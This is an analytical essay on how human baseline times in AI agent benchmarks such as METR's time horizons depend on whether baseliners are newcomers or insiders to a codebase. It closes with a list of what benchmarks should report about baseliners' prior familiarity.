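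Kwa and colleagues point out that their baseliners, besides lacking context, are probably much more skilled than the average software engineer. Greater skill shortens the task times and lack of context lengthens them, so the two effects partly cancel, but nobody knows by how much.

Critics such as the blogger tuesdaybornwhale reply that most real work depends on context. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the tasks as unrealistic and warns against reading too much into even the 80% horizons. METR's researchers accept much of this. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer, Joel Becker distinguished an expert who sees a task for the first time from someone deeply familiar with the work. The researchers and their critics still disagree, mostly about what the measurement is for.

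Contractors are the better choice for comparing AI models over many years. METR can hire them for almost any task and give each new one the same starting conditions. Switching from contractors to maintainers partway through would make AI suddenly appear to get worse. But a trend in contractor time describes progress on self-contained work, and progress on work that needs context could be faster or slower.

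**Replacing an insider.** An employer who wants to know whether an agent could do a maintainer's job should compare the two on the maintainer's own project. The agent should have the documents and conversations that a new employee would get, and its work should count as finished only when the team would accept it. The comparison should also include the time other people spend checking the work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 companies and found that agents raised coding productivity, but that reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. If the reviewers are the people who know the code best, agents may increase the demand for insiders' time.

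A company choosing between an agent and a freelancer should use contractor time, because the freelancer would also be new to the code. If a maintainer is free to do the job, the company should use maintainer time instead. Kwa and colleagues value an expert's time at about $144 an hour. At that rate, the contractor's 81 minutes on Issue 1 cost $194 and the maintainer's 5 minutes cost $12. Kwa and colleagues also found that over 80% of successful agent runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would. An agent at a tenth of the contractor's price would cost $19, which is less than the contractor but more than the maintainer, even before anyone checks its work.

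The right comparison for judging risk depends on how the harm would come about. Someone attacking an unfamiliar computer system usually starts with little inside knowledge, so a skilled outsider is a reasonable reference. If the worry is that AI will speed up AI research, the relevant measure is how much it helps the experienced staff of AI companies, and evaluators can study that without choosing a human baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on the company's internal data and surveys and on interviews with about 15 employees.

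*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

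A company's own agents may also pose a risk if they can read its code, messages and plans. An evaluator who tests such an agent on unfamiliar code, without those records, measures what it can do as a newcomer. If Albanie is right about onboarding, the same agent could do considerably more inside the company than it did in the test.

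## How benchmark designers deal with prior learning

Benchmark designers have to decide how much a baseliner may know before the timer starts. They can choose tasks for which earlier learning matters little, leave learning time out of the record, or hire people who already know the code. If they estimate times instead of measuring them, they have to decide what the imagined person knows. These choices can change a task's recorded length severalfold.

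### Tasks that need little context

METR mostly avoids the problem by choosing self-contained tasks. Most of its longer ones come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks). Their instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, usually with code, data and documentation to start from. Kwa and colleagues confirmed that the instructions were sufficient by having each task completed at least once. METR's own staff did many of these runs, so METR left them out of the baselines. Staff may have known things that the instructions omit, which would weaken the check.

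METR also tries to give each task to people with suitable skills, though Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the matching is probably imperfect. Even well-matched people can differ in what they have already learned. One HCAST task, listed at 9 minutes, is to repair the input files of a molecular simulation that uses a package called oxDNA. The task needs no knowledge of a private codebase, but someone who has used oxDNA will recognise the file format, while an equally good programmer who has not must learn it first.

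METR included very few tasks that penalize a single mistake, partly to keep down the cost of collecting baselines. This probably also narrows the gap between newcomers and insiders, since maintainers often know which harmless-looking changes will break something else.

Choosing such tasks makes a benchmark less realistic. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a limited resource or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional feature lowered the AI success rate by about 8 percentage points, after allowing for task length. AI improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier tasks, but none of those tasks was as messy as writing the research paper. Messiness and the need for context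 are different, but they probably go together, because a tidy task is easier to describe completely.

In RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems, human baseliners had a fixed eight hours to get the best score they could. Every task therefore counts as eight hours long, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of the people who worked for seven to nine hours.

When the time is fixed, unfamiliarity lowers the human score instead of lengthening the task. A baseliner who spends two hours learning how the starting code works has six hours left to improve it. The lower score brings down the pass mark, which makes the task easier for an agent to pass. If METR had used people who already knew the code, the tasks would still count as eight hours long, but the pass marks would be higher. RE-Bench baseliners could also use AI tools, which probably raised their scores and may have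 partly offset their unfamiliarity with the code. HCAST had stricter rules, and METR discarded attempts in which baseliners used forbidden AI tools.

### What the timer includes

METR's shortest tasks, the SWAA set (Software Atomic Actions), take people 1 to 30 seconds, and METR designed the timing to exclude learning. Its own employees answered the questions in a web application built for the purpose. The timer started after they had read the general instructions and stopped when they chose an answer, so the recorded time covers only reading the question and answering it. METR's usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, and ten extra seconds would turn a 2-second task into a 12-second one.

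METR's staff set the times for tasks under a minute, while contractors set most of the longer ones. If staff are twice as fast as contractors at these short tasks, GPT-2's horizon would be 4 seconds in contractor time instead of 2, and the rise to o3's 110 minutes would take 10.7 doublings instead of 11.7. Each doubling would take about 9% longer on average, which is a small correction to a six-year trend.

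HCAST's times include reading the instructions and working out how to submit, which took between a quarter and three quarters of the total on short tasks. A task listed at 10 minutes could therefore involve anywhere from two and a half to seven and a half minutes of work on the task itself.

Only some of the time spent learning should be excluded. People have to learn how to submit an answer only because they are being tested, and an untimed practice task would remove most of that time. Understanding the problem should count because it is part of the job for both the person and the agent. Whether to count time spent learning the repository depends on whom the benchmark is meant to represent, because a freelancer's client pays for that time, while an employer has usually paid for it long before the task begins.

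For tasks in a real repository, designers could give baseliners an untimed introduction to the code. When OpenAI's annotators labelled SWE-bench Verified, they had to imagine an engineer with a few hours' preparation, but hiring real engineers to prepare would not be very expensive. Giving three engineers four paid hours in each of the benchmark's 12 projects would take 144 hours. At the $144 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use for an expert's time, this would cost about $20,700, not including the timed repairs.

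A four-hour introduction to a codebase would still leave people unequally familiar with it. An engineer who has built websites with Django for years would learn more about its code in that time than someone who had never used it. Designers could instead continue the introduction until each person can make a simple change without help, and report how long that took. This would give them both an onboarding time and a repair time.

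### Insiders on their own work

Maintainers don't need an introduction to the codebase, and METR used them both for its internal issues and in its trials of AI tools. But designers are likely to get only one maintainer time per issue, which isn't enough to show whether that time is typical. A repository may have only a few people who know it well, and once one of them has fixed an issue, the others have often seen the fix in review. They would still know the fix if they were given an older version of the code. With contractors, designers can collect as many times per issue as the budget allows.

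Real work also becomes less useful as a test once it is public, because AI developers may train on it. METR keeps most HCAST tasks private to prevent this, but open-source maintainers work in public by default.

Maintainers who take part in a study may also choose which work to submit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves out METR's trial with 57 developers partly for this reason. The same paper describes a data set with working times that were cheaper to collect. The task writers reported how long the work takes in real life, and several reviewers from the same occupation checked and corrected the figures. The reviewers can catch a figure that is implausible for the occupation, but they are less likely to notice that a writer was quick because of years with the same client or files.

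### Practice on similar tasks

A baseliner can also become familiar with a task during the study itself. HCAST groups similar tasks into families, and one family includes separate tasks for making 3-by-3 and 5-by-5 crosswords. Someone who has written a program for the small puzzle can reuse much of it for the large one. METR gives each task in a large family less weight, but this does not correct the recorded times. Kwa and colleagues' description of the baselines mentions no limit on how many tasks from one family a person may attempt, though it refers readers to the HCAST paper for details.

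The practice curve described earlier suggests how large the error could be. If each doubling of experience saves 20% of the time, a person does the second task in a family in 20% less time than if they had done it first. So if everyone does the small crossword before the large one, the measured time for the large one will be 20% shorter than without that practice.

Designers usually randomise or balance the order to deal with this. When half the people start with each puzzle, both geometric means are multiplied by √0.8, or about 0.89. The comparison between the puzzles is fair, but both times are 11% too short. For a family of four tasks, the same calculation shows that every time is about 22% too short. Balancing the order is therefore enough for an experiment that compares two tools, but not for a time horizon, which depends on the absolute times.

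A better rule for measuring time horizons would let each person attempt only one task per family. This would need fewer people than one might expect, because the 97 HCAST tasks in the original study came from 46 families, and one person could still attempt one task from each family that suited their skills.

Researchers who study programming tools often use a *crossover* design, in which every participant works under both conditions. This needs fewer participants, since each person serves as their own comparison. In *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (2016), Vegas, Apa and Juristo warn of carryover, where the effect of the first condition persists into the second. Carryover is a particular problem when studying familiarity, because a programmer who has learned a repository cannot become a newcomer to it again. Researchers therefore cannot balance the order of conditions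 within one repository, and need either a second repository or separate groups of people.

METR used separate groups in its pilot on a fixed research task, so nobody could carry a solution over from one AI model to the other. The disadvantage is that differences between people add noise. If two groups of *n* people attempt the same task, the standard error of the difference in their average log times is

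σ√(2/n),

where σ is the spread of the log times within each group. METR's baselines suggest a σ of about 0.67. With five people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their times would extend by a factor of about 2.3 either way. If contractors took 12 times as long as maintainers on that task, the interval would run from about 5 to 28. Five people per group would therefore be enough to establish a gap of that size on one issue. Measuring it to within 25% would take about 70 people per group.

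ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark outside programming, is designed to measure learning. Its small games come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. The human comparison uses first-time players because someone who had already played a game would not show how quickly people learn it. A contractor in an unfamiliar repository also has to learn, but the recorded time includes both learning the code and repairing it.

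### Failed attempts and pay for speed

METR paid HCAST baseliners a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners, and paid for up to eight hours on a task. The bonuses discourage people from wasting time, but they also favour those who already know the tools. A baseliner who has never used a package is likely to be slower than the others and may earn more by switching to another task. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early when other tasks promised higher earnings.

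Since METR counts only successful attempts, it underestimates a task's length when slow people drop out. The table shows how large the underestimate could be if log times have a spread of 0.67, everyone who needs more than eight hours fails, and everyone else succeeds.

| Group | Typical time without a limit | Share who finish | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 2 hours | 98% | 1.9 hours |
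| Newcomers, 3 times as slow | 6 hours | 67% | 4.2 hours |
| Newcomers, 6 times as slow | 12 hours | 27% | 5.3 hours |

A threefold gap between newcomers and insiders shrinks to a little over twofold, and a sixfold gap to less than threefold. The recorded newcomer times come mainly from the fastest newcomers, who may be the ones with some relevant experience. The time limit, rather than learning on the job, could therefore explain part of the apparent narrowing of the gap on long tasks.

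METR left out failures partly because people sometimes gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted, and it did not want this to make a task count as longer. Including failures would also have required many more baselines to work out how the chance of success rises with time. Kwa and colleagues report that when failures are counted and the baseliners are measured in the same way as an AI, the baseliners have a 50% time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, which the team considers artificially low.

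*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for judging AI against this record of human performance despite its faults. By that measure, AI would reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 to 2027. METR objects that the people were poorly motivated on long tasks.

METR also gives insufficient expertise as a reason for setting human failures aside, since a model may not have the same gap in knowledge. This is reasonable for tools such as DVC, which the AI agents knew and METR's contractors did not. It is less convincing when people fail because they don't understand how the parts of a project fit together, since the agents seemed to struggle with that too. Those failures are evidence of how hard the task is for a newcomer, whether human or AI.

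Designers can include failed attempts in their time estimates while taking into account why people stopped. Suppose three people finish a task in 2, 3 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 5 hours. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2.9 hours. If the other two would each have needed at least 5 hours, the mean for all five is at least 3.6 hours. Statistical methods for incomplete times can estimate how much higher the mean should be, but they usually assume that the people who stopped were otherwise like those who continued. People who are lost in an unfamiliar codebase are more likely to stop, so even the corrected time would probably be too short. Asking people why they stopped would help designers distinguish those who were lost from those who were bored.

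AI horizons grew by over a quarter when ErnestScribbler took failures into account, so the choice matters. Kwa and colleagues also tried using only the fastest or only the slowest successful time for each task with at least two baselines, and found that their results largely held. The fastest time may approximate a well-prepared outsider's, but it can't replace a maintainer's.

### When nobody has done the task

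Only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* have measured human times. In the earlier suite, six of 14 did, so the measured share fell from 43% to 16% as METR added longer tasks. Even a measured time may come from one person, because a task counts as baselined if at least one attempt succeeded, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

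Cost is an obvious reason. People succeed in fewer than half of their attempts at many long tasks, so getting three successful times may take six attempts. For an eight-hour task, that is 48 hours of work, or about $6,900 at Kwa and colleagues' rate. For a 40-hour task, it is 240 hours, or about $34,500. Measuring the 26 long tasks that lack human times would take around 1,250 hours even if each took only eight hours, which is about half the time spent on all the baselines in the original study.

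When nobody had completed a task under baseline conditions, METR's researchers estimated its time from similar tasks with measured times and from runs that staff or others had made to check the task. Estimates based on similar tasks reflect the contractors' lack of familiarity, while those based on check runs may reflect someone who knew more, such as a colleague of the person who wrote the task. The times for METR's longest tasks may therefore combine newcomers' times with times closer to an insider's.

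Kinniment and colleagues devote an appendix to difficulty estimation and baselining in METR's November 2026 suite. Faisal reports that the suite's human times are also mostly estimates, so they may mix times for people new to a codebase with times for people who know it, in the same way.

Epoch AI states its assumption about familiarity unusually clearly. To find out whether AI was speeding up the engineers who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it collected 7,524 merged pull requests from the project's public repository. Three AI models read a summary and a sample of each change and estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to produce it without AI, and Epoch AI used the median estimate.

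Epoch AI prompted the models to imagine an engineer who already knew the codebase, and not to add time for learning it. The estimate still includes time to understand the code relevant to the change. This suits the analysis, because its 41 core contributors already knew the repository. Adding to each pull request the 80 minutes that METR's contractors typically lost on an issue would increase the total by about 10,000 hours, and would assume that the contributors had to relearn the project for every change.

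The three models ranked the changes almost identically, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median pull request the highest estimate of hours was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI found that 8% of the core contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. If the estimates were all too high or too low, both percentages would change. Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

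Epoch AI also tested the estimates on 20 pull requests. Letting the models reason for longer typically changed an estimate by about 10%, and giving them the full change and tools for reading files usually made no further difference. Nobody timed an engineer on the same changes, so these tests show that the estimates are stable but not whether they are accurate. METR had earlier found that a related method usually came within a factor of two or three of human estimates. But those human figures were not measured times, and METR's models, unlike Epoch AI's, had read full records of the agents' work.

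Researchers could test whether the models follow the instruction about familiarity by having them estimate the time for each of METR's four internal issues twice, once for an engineer who knows the codebase and once for a newcomer. The measured times differed by a factor of 5 to 18, so if the two estimates differed by only 20%, the instruction would be having little effect.

Other benchmarks are less clear about whose times they use. *weirdml time horizons*, a forum post that uses human times estimated by language models, finds that horizons double about every five months. Its author warns that these times are not directly comparable with those of METR's contractors. If the models imagine someone more knowledgeable than a contractor, and so underestimate the time for every task by the same factor, the horizons will be too short but the doubling time will still be right.

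*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 tasks in which an agent operates a computer. Two annotators each gave a range for how long a task should take, and the designers used the geometric mean of the two ranges' midpoints. If one annotator chose 10–30 minutes and the other 2–5 hours, the midpoints would be 20 and 210 minutes, and the task would count as 65 minutes. A disagreement that large could easily arise because only one of them had used the application before. Publishing both ranges would show the disagreement, whereas 65 minutes may not be accurate for either person. The combined times still track difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks with expected times under 45 minutes and none in the longest group, which starts at 163 minutes.

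**Estimating human times from AI results.** *BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long tasks take humans without collecting new human times. It estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then uses tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes. Its predictions for other benchmarks agree well with the human annotations available for them.

When the known times come from METR's data, *BRIDGE*'s predictions also depend on whom METR chose to time. A predicted time of an hour means that the task is about as hard for models as one that takes METR's baseliners an hour. The prediction leaves out anything that slows a newcomer but not a model, such as finding out what DVC is, so contractors will take longer than predicted in a repository with many such obstacles. *BRIDGE* is useful for putting benchmarks on a common scale, but it cannot measure how much familiarity changes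 human times.

### What to report

In 2025, Wei, Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and proposed a checklist for reporting them, which covers design, recruitment, analysis and documentation. For software tasks, prior exposure to the codebase deserves several entries of its own. Years of experience are a poor measure of it, since an engineer with ten years' experience may have spent anywhere from none to all of them on the project in question. Brand and Denain had to guess how well METR's engineers knew the SWE-bench repositories, which a few questions before each attempt would have settled.

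A benchmark that gives human times should state:

- how long each baseliner had worked on the codebase, how recently, and whether they had used the software without working on its code;
- whether they had written the code or the issue, or had seen the fix or any discussion of it;
- which related tasks they had already attempted, and in what order;
- what preparation they had, and whether the timer covered the instructions, the installation of tools and the reading of documentation;
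- whether they could use AI tools or ask someone who knew the project;
- how the designers paid them, what time limit applied, and how many people failed, after how long and why;
- which times are measurements and which are estimates, and how well the imagined person knows the code.
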